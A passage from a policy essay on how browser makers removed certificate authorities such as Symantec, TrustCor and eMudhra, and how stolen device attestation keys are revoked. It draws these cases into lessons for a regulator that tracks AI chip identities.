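The reuse of old checks was another problem. CAs could normally reuse information about a customer for up to 39 months, so a new operator could have issued thousands of certificates based on checks by Symantec or CrossCert. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) limited any certificate based on such information to 13 months. DigiCert later reported that it had rechecked all the customers.

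Some issuers under Symantec's roots received an exemption. Google ran one of these CAs and Apple seven, which they used for their own sites and services. Markham (2017), in *Mozilla’s Plan for Symantec Roots*, explained that nobody had questioned the two companies' conduct and that a year was too short for them to move. Some of their products might accept only certificates under a Symantec root, and they would have to test large numbers of devices with any new supplier. Mozilla therefore planned to keep three GeoTrust roots in its store and write code so that Firefox would accept only the exempted CAs under them. It wanted the two companies to get signatures from more than one other CA, to avoid the same dependence in future.

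The exemption is open to criticism because Google helped write the sanction and also benefited from the exemption. Other companies with devices tied to Symantec's roots got no such exemption, though cross-signing helped some of them. The criterion was still reasonable. Google and Apple controlled their own issuing keys and had their own audits, so Symantec's faults were little reason to doubt the certificates that Google and Apple issued.

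There was also a technical risk. Other software copies Mozilla's root store, but David Illsley pointed out in the same discussion that it might not copy the special code. Such software would keep accepting everything under the three roots. A simple list of accepted roots cannot express "only these issuers" or "only after this date", so a regulator that may want to phase out a chip issuer should, from the start, build such conditions into its acceptance list and the software that reads it.

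### The sale to DigiCert

Symantec never rebuilt its systems. On 11 July 2017, more than two weeks before Google's final plan, Fortune's *Symantec Explores Selling Part of its Business for More Than $1 Billion* (2017) carried a Reuters report that the company was in talks to sell its certificate business, partly to get out of the dispute with Google. The business had revenue of about $400 million, a tiny fraction of NVIDIA's. Symantec had bought most of it in 2010 for $1.28 billion.

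On 2 August Symantec (2017) announced that it would sell its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and a stake of roughly 30% in DigiCert. Its chief executive said the sale would let Symantec concentrate on security products for large companies. The companies completed the sale on 31 October, a month before Symantec was due to hand over certificate issuance.

Mozilla feared that Symantec might carry on under a new name. On the day the sale closed, Mozilla's *Statement on DigiCert's Proposed Purchase of Symantec's CA* (2017) said that the phase-out would continue and that a CA should not escape a sanction through a merger. It noted that a company that buys a rival can end up run by the rival's managers. Mozilla would be concerned if DigiCert kept issuing certificates from large parts of Symantec's infrastructure, Symantec's staff continued without retraining, Symantec's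 processes displaced DigiCert's, or Symantec's managers appeared to control the merged company.

DigiCert then had to replace the certificates before the deadlines. It offered each customer a free replacement, valid until the original's expiry date (DigiCert, 2017). It also replaced Symantec's issuing systems, trained more staff to check customers, and built a tool for ordering many certificates at once. *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust of Symantec-Issued TLS* (Rowley, 2018) reports that DigiCert also made millions of calls and emails.

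Many website owners still had not replaced their certificates. In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most visited websites had a certificate that browsers were about to refuse, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use* reported. By September the figure was 1–2%, according to DigiCert's Rowley. DigiCert had an interest in presenting the change as a success, but Mozilla's data a few weeks later gave a similar figure of well over 1%, or more than 10,000 sites.

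Mozilla considered this too many. It postponed the last step from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64, later in 2018, and acknowledged that the delay increased the risk to its users. Google kept to its October date but phased in the change. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains that Chrome 70 at first refused the remaining certificates for only a small percentage of users, and that Google raised the share to 100% over several weeks. Site owners who had missed every email could thus learn of the problem from a few visitors before it affected everyone.

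From the forum post in January 2017 to Chrome 70, the process took 21 months.

### Punishment or negotiated exit

Symantec lost the right to issue certificates for the web's main browsers despite everything it offered, but it had considerable influence on the timetable. Taking Symantec's latest responses into account, Google set the first cut-off in its final plan eight months later than it had once suggested. The plan also left Symantec a way to regain that right, but Symantec chose to sell its certificate business instead.

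The financial penalty looks moderate. Symantec received about three-quarters of its 2010 purchase price in cash, after seven years of revenue, and kept a share in its successor's profits. The business might have sold for more without the dispute, but no published figure shows how much more. Another CA might therefore conclude that it could sell its customer base at a good price if browsers distrusted it. However, the buyer would have to be a CA that browsers accept, and Mozilla warned in its statement that it would judge how the merged company was run.

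Symantec's departure was more a negotiated exit than a punishment. Browser makers wanted to stop relying on Symantec's checks, and they did, but they showed little interest in punishing the company.

Part of the burden fell on website owners instead. In the discussion of Google's first plan, one owner accused Google of harming "innocent bystanders" to punish Symantec. He had already lost his certificates when browsers distrusted StartCom, a cheaper CA, and he thought it very unlikely that a Symantec certificate would ever hurt anyone. He wanted Google to leave the certificates alone and make Symantec repeat its checks under audit. Others answered that the owners should blame Symantec and buy elsewhere.

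The complaint was partly justified. DigiCert's replacements were free, but owners had to find every affected server and install new certificates at their own expense. Some had to do this twice, because Chrome 70 also rejected replacements that came from Symantec's old systems, such as one issued in August 2017 to replace a certificate from 2015.

Repeating the checks would not have been enough, however, because Symantec could recheck only the certificates it knew about. A false certificate issued before June 2016 might have been missing from both Symantec's records and the logs. To protect users from such a certificate, a browser has to refuse every certificate it cannot distinguish from the false one, including those of honest owners.

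A participant in Mozilla's discussion suggested a way to tell them apart. Symantec could put all its older certificates into the logs, and in return Mozilla would drop an earlier penalty for them. If anyone later found an older certificate missing from the logs, the penalty would apply at once. Browser makers did not adopt this. The rule would have been awkward to enforce in every browser for millions of certificates without log receipts, and replacing the certificates was easier. Chip owners, by contrast, can't replace their chips' identities, but a regulator can store a complete list of them. The regulator would do better to have the chipmaker log its old identities, then check them against independent production records and refuse only those that fail.

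### What made the phase-out possible

Website owners could easily replace their certificates and choose another CA, and they would have needed new certificates within about three years anyway. Chrome and Firefox used nearly the same dates, and Apple and Microsoft followed, so an owner could not keep a Symantec certificate and tell visitors to change browsers. Google was not sure at first that the other browser makers would act too, because neither Apple nor Microsoft announced such decisions in advance.

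Symantec's cooperation also helped. The company supplied figures on its partners, agreed to the handover date, and transferred its customers and the keys of its old roots. It had good reason to cooperate, because a buyer would have paid much less for customers whose certificates were about to fail.

For chips, an independent operator could take over the factory-level issuer and sign new device identities, while the chipmaker went on designing and selling the product. DigiCert could check Symantec's customers from its own offices, but an operator for chip identities would need access to the factory, because it would have to read each new chip's public key on the production line with equipment the chipmaker cannot alter. The chipmaker would have to agree to this, or a government would have to compel it to.

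The operator would be less independent for chips already sold. Before signing new certificates for their existing keys, it would need the chipmaker's or the packaging firm's records to tell which keys belong to genuine chips. DigiCert, by contrast, could discard Symantec's records and check each domain again. The chipmaker would also keep control of the firmware.

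## Removing an issuer for its ties and conduct: TrustCor, 2022, and later cases

TrustCor, a small CA registered in Panama, lost its place in the main root stores in late 2022, although nobody had found it signing false certificates as Symantec had. Browser makers objected to its links with a company that had distributed spyware and were not satisfied with its explanations.

### The evidence against TrustCor

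Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary and Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley, had found hidden data-collecting code in some Android apps. The Panamanian company Measurement Systems supplied it in a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that app makers add to their own. TechTarget's *Mozilla, Microsoft drop Trustcor as root certificate authority* recounts newspaper reports that records tied Measurement Systems to Vostrom Holdings, an American defence contractor and the parent of Packet Forensics. In 2010 Wired had reported that Packet Forensics sold devices for intercepting encrypted traffic with forged certificates. A friendly CA would be valuable to such a business, because browsers would accept any certificate the CA signed.

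In November 2022 the researchers described TrustCor's links to these companies on Mozilla's public policy forum (Mozilla, 2022). TrustCor and Measurement Systems had registered in Panama a month apart and listed the same officers. Vostrom had registered a web address that led to TrustCor's site.

TrustCor also ran an email service, MsgSafe, and a test version of MsgSafe's Android app contained the SDK. In every other app the researchers examined, the SDK's code was scrambled to hide how it worked. The MsgSafe copy was readable and sent its data to a server at MsgSafe's own address. An ordinary customer of Measurement Systems is very unlikely to have received such a version.

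The researchers found no false certificates, and Google found none when it studied those TrustCor had issued to websites. But Google added other "coincidences", such as that TrustCor's auditor worked for no other accepted CA, and that an arbitration panel had found in 2018 that TrustCor held in bad faith a domain imitating a tyre brand.

### Two weeks to answer

Mozilla gave TrustCor until 22 November, about two weeks, to reply in public. It asked how the SDK had got into the app, who owned and ran the companies, and whether the app had stored any private keys. It also wanted the auditor's qualifications and TrustCor's own assessment of the risks and benefits of keeping its roots. Mozilla announced in advance what it would do with the answers:

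- If it needed more time after 22 November, Firefox would refuse TrustCor certificates dated after 29 November while the discussion continued.
- If TrustCor refuted the allegations, Mozilla would lift any such restriction.
- If the concerns proved founded but nothing suggested misuse of certificates, existing certificates could run until they expired, and Mozilla would then remove the roots.
- If there was reason to suspect misuse, or if TrustCor backdated certificates, Mozilla would remove the roots without waiting.

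Rachel McPherson, who ran TrustCor's operations, denied any current relationship with Measurement Systems or Packet Forensics. She wrote that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared a group of investors only until mid-2021, and that an "exclusion agreement" had always kept shareholders away from the CA. She said a contract developer had added the SDK without permission and set up the server, which only forwarded the data elsewhere. She also said the developer had never had access to the CA's systems and that MsgSafe had never released the app beyond a small group of testers.

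Another forum member defended TrustCor. He had worked with one of its representatives on network security rules for CAs and praised that person's contribution. He also thought TrustCor had handled its four earlier incidents properly.

But McPherson would not fully describe the company's legal structure, citing her lawyers' advice. She argued that the exclusion agreement made ownership irrelevant, even if the owner were "the devil himself". Outsiders had little way to check how well the agreement worked.

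Mozilla announced its decision on 30 November. It listed the facts that TrustCor had not disputed and separated them from unproven allegations, such as a report that the same man had once headed both companies. The undisputed facts included that one person ran both the CA and MsgSafe from day to day, that TrustCor had shared officers with Measurement Systems until at least 2021, and that there was no evidence of false certificates.

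Mozilla then weighed the risks of trusting TrustCor against the benefits. TrustCor had based much of its claim to be useful on MsgSafe, a service advertised as end-to-end encrypted, which should mean that only the sender and recipient can read a message. But MsgSafe's web version sent messages to the server in a form the server could read. This left little benefit, and Mozilla concluded that the risks outweighed it.

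### How each browser maker removed TrustCor

| | Cut-off | Older certificates | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 30 November 2022 | Accepted until they expire, unless TrustCor misuses or backdates certificates | Risks outweigh benefits |
| Apple | 30 November 2022 | Accepted until they expire | Problems with audits |
| Microsoft | 1 November 2022 | Accepted | None given on the forum |
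| Google | Chrome 111, March 2023 | Refused | Loss of confidence |

Mozilla and Apple used a distrust-after date, as Google later did with Firmaprofesional. Firefox, however, compares that date with the start date in the certificate rather than the time the certificate was logged. Since TrustCor's certificates lasted about a year at most, nearly all would have expired by the end of 2023. Apple therefore expected to remove the roots completely in 2024, according to its *Information about distrusting TrustCor Systems Certification Authorities*.

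A distrust-after date lets website owners keep using certificates signed before that date, but browsers also keep accepting any false certificates signed before it. That was a reasonable risk with TrustCor, since nobody had a specific reason to doubt its old certificates.

Mozilla threatened faster removal to deter TrustCor from backdating certificates. The public logs could have exposed backdated website certificates, but email certificates did not have to appear in any log, so Mozilla had little besides the threat to keep TrustCor from backdating those.

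Microsoft chose a date that had already passed. McPherson complained that more than 1,200 customers had bought certificates in November that Microsoft's software now rejected, and that Microsoft had given TrustCor no notice. Choosing a past date seems to have done nothing for security, since there was no more reason to suspect a certificate from November than one from October.

Google was slower but stricter. It announced its decision on 15 December, giving website owners about 12 weeks before Chrome 111 began refusing every TrustCor certificate, regardless of when it was issued. Google also removed the roots from Android.

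Certifi, a package that copies Mozilla's root store for Python programs, dropped TrustCor entirely in its release of 7 December, according to an advisory on GitHub. Programs that installed the update would have rejected websites that Firefox still accepted. With Symantec, people had feared that such copies would accept too many certificates.

Mozilla also blocked two ways around the sanction. It would not let another accepted CA cross-sign TrustCor's roots. If TrustCor became a subordinate of another CA, that CA would have to check applicants and sign certificates on its own systems.

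### Who has to prove what

Google explained on the forum that the discussion "did not demonstrate why continued trust is justified". Its current policy describes the Chrome Root Store in almost the same words, as a list of CAs that have demonstrated why Google should keep trusting them. The issuer therefore has to keep justifying that trust, and a browser maker can remove it without proving wrongdoing.

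By this logic, removing an issuer makes sense roughly when *p* × *H* > *V*, where *p* is the chance that the issuer will abuse its position or lose control of it, *H* is the harm if that happens, and *V* is the value that users would lose if browsers removed it. Equivalently, removal makes sense when *p* is greater than *V*/*H*.

Almost any accepted CA can sign for any website, so the harm from a betrayal (*H*) is about the same for a small CA as for a large one, but what users would lose by its removal (*V*) is much greater for a large one. Suppose a betrayal would do users 1,000 units of harm. If removing a small CA would do them one unit of harm, removal is justified once the chance of betrayal exceeds 0.1%. For a large CA whose removal would do 100 units of harm, the chance would have to exceed 10%.

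The inequality fits browser makers' treatment of TrustCor, although they publish no such calculations. Google found that only about 35% of the names in TrustCor's website certificates were publicly reachable. Of those, 59% used a TrustCor certificate, or about 21% of all the names. Most belonged to services that give home devices an address on the internet. TrustCor replied that such devices are often offline and that other CAs had neglected their owners. Even so, few people would notice if browsers removed TrustCor.

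### The case that TrustCor was treated unfairly

Ristić (2022), in *TrustCor Not Trusted*, thought the web was better off without TrustCor but was uneasy about how it was removed. There was no "smoking gun", and the company had not breached its technical obligations. Circumstantial evidence, evasive answers and a small market share had been enough to remove it. In practice, a CA cannot stay in business if even one of the four big root programs drops it, and each program decides at its own discretion. Ristić expected European officials especially to ask which rule TrustCor had broken.

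TrustCor called the decisions a "disturbing shift" in how browser makers treat CAs. McPherson pointed out that root stores also include CAs owned by governments and defence companies, some in countries with grave human rights records. She implied that if such ties were disqualifying, browser makers were applying the rule only to TrustCor.

The main reply is that browser makers cannot safely wait for proof. A CA that intends to help a spy needs to sign only a few false certificates, when it chooses, and the victims may never find out. A rule that required a false certificate before removal would not protect the first victims. Mozilla's objection was also narrower than McPherson suggested. It concerned a CA tied to a malware distributor by both ownership and operation, and government ownership of a CA does not establish a similar tie.

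This reply justifies acting on suspicion, but it does not show that browser makers would act on the same suspicion against a CA with millions of customers, and the inequality above implies that they shouldn't. Small issuers can reasonably object to this unequal treatment, and their best protection is procedure. Mozilla's procedure was good by the standards of a private organisation. It asked specific questions, announced the possible outcomes and rested its decision on facts TrustCor had not disputed. Microsoft took no part in the discussion, and nobody independent reviewed either decision.

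### From ties to conduct: Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Google has since applied the same standard to CAs whose ownership was not in question. In June 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, an established American CA. Google acted because of Entrust's record of poor compliance. *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024) describes a long period of failures, which Mozilla had also criticised some weeks earlier. Entrust's customers included MoneyGram and the accounting firm EY (9to5Google, 2024), so Google was willing to remove an issuer that well-known companies relied on.

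For Entrust, Google (2024) used a then-new feature that applies the cut-off to a certificate's earliest log timestamp instead of its start date, so backdating a certificate no longer evades the cut-off. Google originally set the cut-off at 31 October 2024 but later moved the change to Chrome 131.

On 30 May 2025 Google announced the same sanction for Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and Netlock, a Hungarian one, with a cut-off of 31 July. Google cited compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress, but named no incident. It told website owners which issuer names to look for, and these included Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan. Apple had already distrusted one Netlock root in November 2024, according to CyberMaterial's *Chrome To Distrust Two More CA Certificates*.

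An issuer whose new certificates Chrome will not trust has little reason to behave well while its old ones expire. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) therefore warned both issuers to keep following the rules until Google removed their roots. If they didn't, Google might remove the roots sooner or impose name constraints, which limit a CA to certain domains. Companies that use the certificates on internal networks can override the sanction by installing the root on their own computers.

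### Proof and doubt at eMudhra, 2026

A far more alarming case than Firmaprofesional's began on 17 October 2026, when a researcher reported that anyone could work out the private keys behind eight issuing certificates of eMudhra, an Indian CA. The keys should have been huge random numbers, but each was below 256, and one was 4. According to NDTV Profit's *eMudhra Shares Crash 20% After Browsers Move To Distrust Some Of Its Global TLS Certificates*, Google blocked the six certificates meant for websites within 100 minutes of receiving the report. Mozilla recovered the keys itself in under two hours.

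The fault began at a key ceremony in April 2025, when eMudhra's own script for moving keys between two brands of security module cut each of these keys to its first byte. The certificates then passed two yearly audits, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*. Singh, in *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised*, found no confirmed misuse, and no website certificates signed with the weak keys had appeared in the public logs before Chrome blocked them.

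At first eMudhra said its other keys were safe, but it withdrew that assurance after finding that their secret parts had been in the ordinary memory of the ceremony computer, and it revoked eight more issuing certificates. On 22 October it decided to leave the website certificate business, which brought in 1% of its revenue, according to *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026). Google and Mozilla would let the older certificates expire. Apple was due to stop accepting them on 30 November, and Microsoft planned to remove all ten remaining roots from 16 November.

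Browser makers blocked the eight weak keys within hours or days without waiting to hear eMudhra's side, because anyone could verify the problem by calculation. They took weeks to decide what to do about its other roots, and the decisions depended on how far each still believed eMudhra. A chip regulator could make the same distinction. If a researcher signs a message with a chipmaker's factory key, the regulator can refuse that issuer's new certificates at once and hold a hearing afterwards. If the regulator has only doubts, it should hold the hearing first.

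### Which ties would count against a chipmaker

McPherson wrote that if a shared investor is enough to link two companies, most businesses come under suspicion, including other CAs. A chip regulator would have to answer this argument. A workable test would be whether the tie gives somebody both the means and a motive to obtain false chip identities or get bad firmware approved.

Most shareholders in a large listed chipmaker would pass this test easily. A controlling owner who can replace the people in charge of the signing keys would fail unless the chipmaker could show that the owner can't access the keys. An agreement on paper, like TrustCor's, would be weak evidence. The regulator would want to see separate staff and systems, and to know who can override them.

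Every chipmaker is also subject to some government that might order it to certify a false identity, so a regulator that rejected chipmakers on that ground would have none left to accept. Exposure to such an order is a reason to require safeguards, such as logging every identity where other governments can see it, but not to remove a chipmaker. Evidence that a chipmaker had secretly obeyed an order would justify removal, because the chipmaker would then have issued false certificates.

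Surveillance products need a similar distinction. Selling GPUs to a spyware company reveals little about how a chipmaker guards its keys, but hidden data collection in the chipmaker's own driver would be worse than anything found in MsgSafe, TrustCor's email app. TrustCor could at least claim that its CA ran on separate systems from the app. A chipmaker has no such separation, so deceptive code in one part of its software would cast doubt on the chip's reports.

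### Could a public authority act on lost confidence?

Google can remove an issuer because it no longer trusts the company. A public authority usually has to have a legal basis, hear the company first and give reasons that hold up in court. American courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or capricious, and EU law gives companies a right to be heard and to receive reasons. A regulator could not have removed TrustCor under a law that allowed removal only for false certificates.

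Legislators could solve much of this by requiring chipmakers to justify their continued acceptance as a condition of staying on the list. A chipmaker would have to disclose its owners and officers, answer the regulator's questions by a deadline, and carry out the improvements it promises after an incident. McPherson argued that no rule required a CA to list all its owners. Had CAs faced such a condition, her refusal to describe the company's structure would have been a breach, and the regulator could have cited it when Ristić asked which rule TrustCor had broken.

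Poor conduct is easier to turn into a legal case than suspicious ties. An authority in Google's position could have cited each missed deadline and broken promise in the public incident reports of Chunghwa Telecom or Netlock. It would have needed that detail, because Google's phrase "patterns of concerning behavior" would not have been enough. To act on ties, the authority has to predict what a company might do, and its best evidence may come from intelligence services that won't let the chipmaker see it, which leaves the chipmaker unable to rebut it.

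Most of Mozilla's procedure would suit a public authority if an appeal were added. Microsoft's backdated cut-off would be much harder to defend, because it penalised customers for purchases made before anyone had warned them.

The inequality could also cause legal trouble. A regulator that followed it would remove a minor chipmaker on evidence it would consider too weak to remove NVIDIA, and the minor chipmaker could complain of unequal treatment. The regulator's decisions would be easier to defend if it required equally strong evidence against both companies and let their importance affect only the sanction.

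## What happens when a chip's identity key is stolen

Even if a chipmaker guards its own signing keys well, somebody may steal the private key of an individual chip. The thief can then use any computer to sign false attestations in the chip's name, backed by the chip's genuine certificate. The chipmaker may have done nothing wrong, so a regulator would judge it mainly by how it responds.

### Intel's response in 2025

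In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that they could extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server processors and use them to pass checks, including those on NVIDIA GPUs, SC Media reported.

The TEE.Fail researchers told Intel about the attack in April, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel's notice of 28 October, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated the company's earlier position that its processors' protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same view, as SecurityWeek reported, and neither company planned a fix.

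However, Intel did update its revocation list to block the fake attestations that the researchers' program produced with a genuine Intel key. In a post on its community forum, Intel asked everyone who verifies its processors to make sure their copy of the list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the notice.

The researchers had already supplied a sample verification tool that included an outdated copy of the revocation list, so anyone who used the tool unchanged would still see the fake attestations pass.

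Once a theft is known, the stolen key stays useful for as long as the chipmaker takes to revoke it, plus the age of the oldest revocation list that verifiers accept. If a chipmaker took 12 days and a verifier accepted month-old lists, the thief would have about six weeks. Browser makers shorten the wait after revocation by sending their lists to every browser, but Intel could only ask verifiers to use recent lists. In NVIDIA's published example, an answer from its status service expires after a day, but this doesn't help until NVIDIA has revoked the key.

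### Attacks by the chip's owner

Intel's position on physical attacks suits a cloud customer better than a regulator. Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. It adds that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A bank that rents computing power may accept this, because it already trusts the cloud company's guards and mainly wants to know that its data is on one of the company's machines. A regulator has to worry about the data-centre owner, who has unlimited access to the chips and may have a motive to cheat. The owner's list of certificates doesn't show what the owner has done to the machines.

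Confidential computing relies on secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In Intel's defence, the company had published the limits of its memory protection in 2021, and probably no chip can withstand a well-equipped laboratory indefinitely. A regulator can rely on limited protection if it knows the limits, but it would need seals, cameras or inspections to guard against the attacks that the chip's protection doesn't cover.

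Intel's revocation also shows that a chipmaker can cancel the keys an attack exposes even if it declines to defend against that attack. Regulators should require chipmakers to cancel exposed keys, whatever they say about defending against the attack.

### Keys shared by thousands of phones

Google has dealt with leaked device keys on Android phones for years. Android's key attestation lets a server, such as a bank's, check that an app's keys are in secure hardware and that the phone started with approved software. Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that makers of phones with Android 8 or later had to install a batch key from Google on each device at the factory.

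Phones shared attestation keys for privacy, since an app could use a unique key to track a phone. A copy of Google's older rules, published by the phone maker Unplugged, gives the example of one key for every 100,000 phones of a model. The Android Open Source Project's compatibility requirements now require only that attestation keys not work as permanent device identifiers.

Some manufacturers failed to protect the keys. *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from A-SIT Plus, a company that makes attestation-checking software, describes a market for leaked keys among people who modify their phones. Google forbids manufacturers from selling phones with unprotected keys, but automatic tests can't fully check this, so Google relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

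Google publishes a single list of the keys it has cancelled. Each key on the list is either permanently revoked or temporarily suspended. The list can also give a reason, such as a compromised key or a software flaw. Barnes and Willden report that Google built this list because the standard methods, including the status protocol that NVIDIA uses, were not flexible enough.

Google's policy, in Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, makes every leaked key eligible for revocation, typically within several days of discovery. Google may take longer if many phones depend on the key, and it usually waits until those phones have new keys if it can supply them securely. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that traded keys often last between a few days and a couple of weeks.

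Google has reason to hesitate before revoking a key. If a key shared by 100,000 phones leaks from one of them, revoking it also cuts off the other 99,999. Their owners did nothing wrong, and XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that only a repair by the manufacturer would help.

A recent case may show how this affects owners. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that owners of Pixel 4 and Pixel 5 phones with unmodified software could no longer make contactless payments, and that resetting the phones didn't help. According to a message attributed to Google's support staff, 17,000 users were affected and nobody could fix the problem. An expert on Google's support forum claimed that Google had revoked its trust in the Pixel 4 range over "severe security issues".

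PiunikaWeb could not confirm this. Another possible cause is that Google had begun to require recent security updates for its strictest check, and these phones no longer receive any. Whatever the cause, a remote check rejected phones that still worked, and one owner reported being offered €95 off a new Pixel. A data centre would expect considerably more compensation for a rejected GPU.

The H100 avoids the batch problem because each GPU has its own identity key. A regulator counting chips needs unique identities anyway, and data centres have a weaker claim to anonymity than phone users.

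### Certificates issued after the sale

Google's long-term answer to leaked keys is to issue attestation certificates over the internet. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the steps:

1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair inside its secure hardware. The manufacturer reads out the public key at the factory and uploads it to Google.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates separate attestation keys and requests certificates for them. It signs the request with its permanent private key.
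3. Google checks the request against the uploaded public key and returns certificates that generally last up to two months.
4. The phone requests new certificates when the old ones expire or run out.

Manufacturers no longer have to store secret attestation keys in the factory, and Google can revoke one phone's certificates without affecting other phones. Google can also refuse certificates to a phone with compromised software until the owner installs an update.

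According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, a phone's certificates can include roughly how many certificates Google issued to the phone in the last 30 days. A number far above the average suggests that somebody is using the phone to obtain certificates for other devices.

The change has taken years. In 2022 Google planned to make it compulsory with Android 13, but its documentation now lists Android 15 as the first version to require it. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only the new method. Older phones with factory keys can't switch, and they stayed on the old root certificate when Google began using a new one in February 2026, so relying parties have to support both.

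A chipmaker could issue short-lived certificates to AI chips in the same way. If it stopped renewing a stolen key's certificate, verifiers would reject the key within two months, even if they never fetched a revocation list. But data centres would depend on the renewal server, and a chipmaker, or a government with power over it, could disable their chips' identities by declining to renew the certificates. A regulator could guard against this by keeping its own copy of the factory public keys and running a second renewal server.

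A thief who obtains a chip's permanent private key can request new certificates just as the chip does. Remote issuance therefore protects against theft of the temporary keys but not of the permanent one.

### When an update can give a chip a new key

Some chips can replace a stolen attestation key without a factory visit. Server processors from Intel and AMD derive their attestation keys from a permanent secret and the security version of their firmware. Write *S* for the secret, *v* for the version and *F* for a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The attestation key is then

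*K*ᵥ = *F*(*S*, *v*).

The hardware lets firmware compute the key for its own version and earlier ones, but not for later ones. If a flaw in version 7 exposes *K*₇, the chipmaker fixes the flaw in version 8, and the updated chip derives *K*₈, which the thief can't compute without *S*. The chipmaker uses its records of the chip to certify *K*₈, and verifiers stop accepting *K*₇.

Owners need time to install such an update. Intel has separate verification results for processors that are out of date and for those that need a different configuration. It also describes how verifiers can allow a grace period. A longer grace period helps honest owners, but a thief with an old key may also be able to pass verification until it ends.

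Whether an update works depends on what the thief has and who has the chip.

| What happened | Can an update restore the chip's identity? |
|---|---|
| A firmware flaw exposed an attestation key | Yes, if the permanent secret stayed safe |
| Somebody took an attestation key from the hardware and no longer has the chip | Yes, on the same condition |
| Somebody took an attestation key and still has the chip | Only until that person repeats the theft |
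| Somebody obtained the permanent secret | No |
| The chipmaker no longer supports the chip | No, because nobody will supply the update |

On the H100, the attestation key depends on the firmware, but the identity key is fixed in the fuses. A firmware update would therefore replace a stolen attestation key. It would not help if someone stole the identity key, because the thief could use that key to certify new attestation keys and claim any firmware version.

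In April 2026, Intel responded to a researcher who claimed to have found a key that protects the device-specific keys of Gemini Lake, an older processor family (Intel, 2026). Leaking such a key can endanger every chip in a family. Intel had already ended regular servicing for some of the affected products, so their owners could not count on an update. AI chips will also outlive their support periods, and a regulator may care about old ones for as long as they can do useful work.

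Customers may not find out in advance what a chipmaker can do to restore trust after a key is stolen. In a post on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a customer named Elod asked which recovery methods Intel supported, how long they took, and when verifiers would start rejecting the stolen key. He pointed out that someone could have taken the key from a second-hand processor months or years before its new owner installed it. He also asked whether physically inspecting the machine, then locking and sealing it, could establish that a key was safe. The post had no replies as of 29 November 2025. A regulator should get written answers to such questions before it accepts a chip model.

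### Why theft leaves little evidence

Unlike a false certificate on the web, a stolen chip key adds no entry to a public log, because the thief uses the chip's genuine certificate. Somebody has to detect the theft from how the key is used.

Google often finds leaked phone keys through attestation analysis, social media and other public sites, and reports from researchers. Many buyers want the same leaked key, and heavy reuse makes it easy to notice.

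A data-centre owner who wants to hide missing GPUs would use each stolen key only once. Suppose the owner takes the identity keys from 100 of its 10,000 GPUs, sells those GPUs to a smuggler and has an ordinary server answer in their place. The server answers once for each identity, from the expected site, and no copy of the key appears in public. A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys usually have surprisingly little effect on security, but it makes an exception for attackers who, like this owner, control the device and can manage its use carefully.

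The regulator would have to look for the chips themselves. If inspectors chose 300 of the 10,000 GPUs at random and tried to locate them, there would be a 95% chance that at least one was among the 100 missing. The inspectors would need to compare markings on the hardware with the regulator's records, because the server would pass any remote test.

Chipmakers also have less reason than browser makers to act quickly once they learn of a theft. Browser makers compile revocation lists for certificates that other companies issued, and Google is in a similar position with most Android phones, though not with its own Pixels. Intel and NVIDIA publish revocations for their own products, and each revocation may suggest that a product's security failed and may lead the customer to ask for a replacement.

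### One public record for many manufacturers

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, runs a public record of many manufacturers' authenticators, such as the small USB keys people use to log in to websites. Websites use the record to get current information about each model, including the certificates they need to verify it (FIDO Alliance, 2018). When a user registers an authenticator, the website's server looks up the model and checks the device's attestation signature (FIDO Alliance, *FIDO Metadata Statement*, 2025).

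The record also contains status reports on security problems. StrongKey, which makes software for such servers, lists statuses for the compromise of a model's attestation key, remote and physical attacks on users' keys, the availability of an update, and revocation. The alliance thus has a public category for physical attacks, which Intel and AMD treat as outside their responsibility.

Each website decides how to respond to a model's status. By default, StrongKey's server refuses a revoked model but ignores a notice that an update is available, though a bank could be stricter. Duboucher (2022), in *MDS Validations during Authentication*, says websites should fetch the record about once a day. Authenticators attest only at registration, so websites should also update the status of devices already registered.

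Chip regulators in several countries could share a record like this and still make their own decisions. An independent body would need to be able to add entries without the chipmaker's consent. StrongKey's server looks up status by make and model, but a record for chips would also need entries for individual chips. If one GPU's key leaked, a warning about the whole model would cast doubt on perhaps a million others.

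### Revocation duties for a chipmaker

A regulator could model its deadlines on those for certificate authorities. A chipmaker would report credible evidence of a stolen key within 24 hours and suspend the key at the same time. Within five days, it would revoke the key permanently, certify a replacement or explain why the report was wrong. Google's experience with phones suggests that a few days is realistic, and suspensions are simpler to handle for chips with unique keys because a mistake affects only one chip.

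Competitors or vandals might file false reports to get someone's chips suspended. The regulator could ask the person reporting the theft to prove that they can use the key outside the chip. For instance, it could choose a random number and ask for a signed report that gives this number as the hash of the firmware. A genuine chip would not sign such a report, so a valid signature would show that the key, or the chip's reporting, was compromised.

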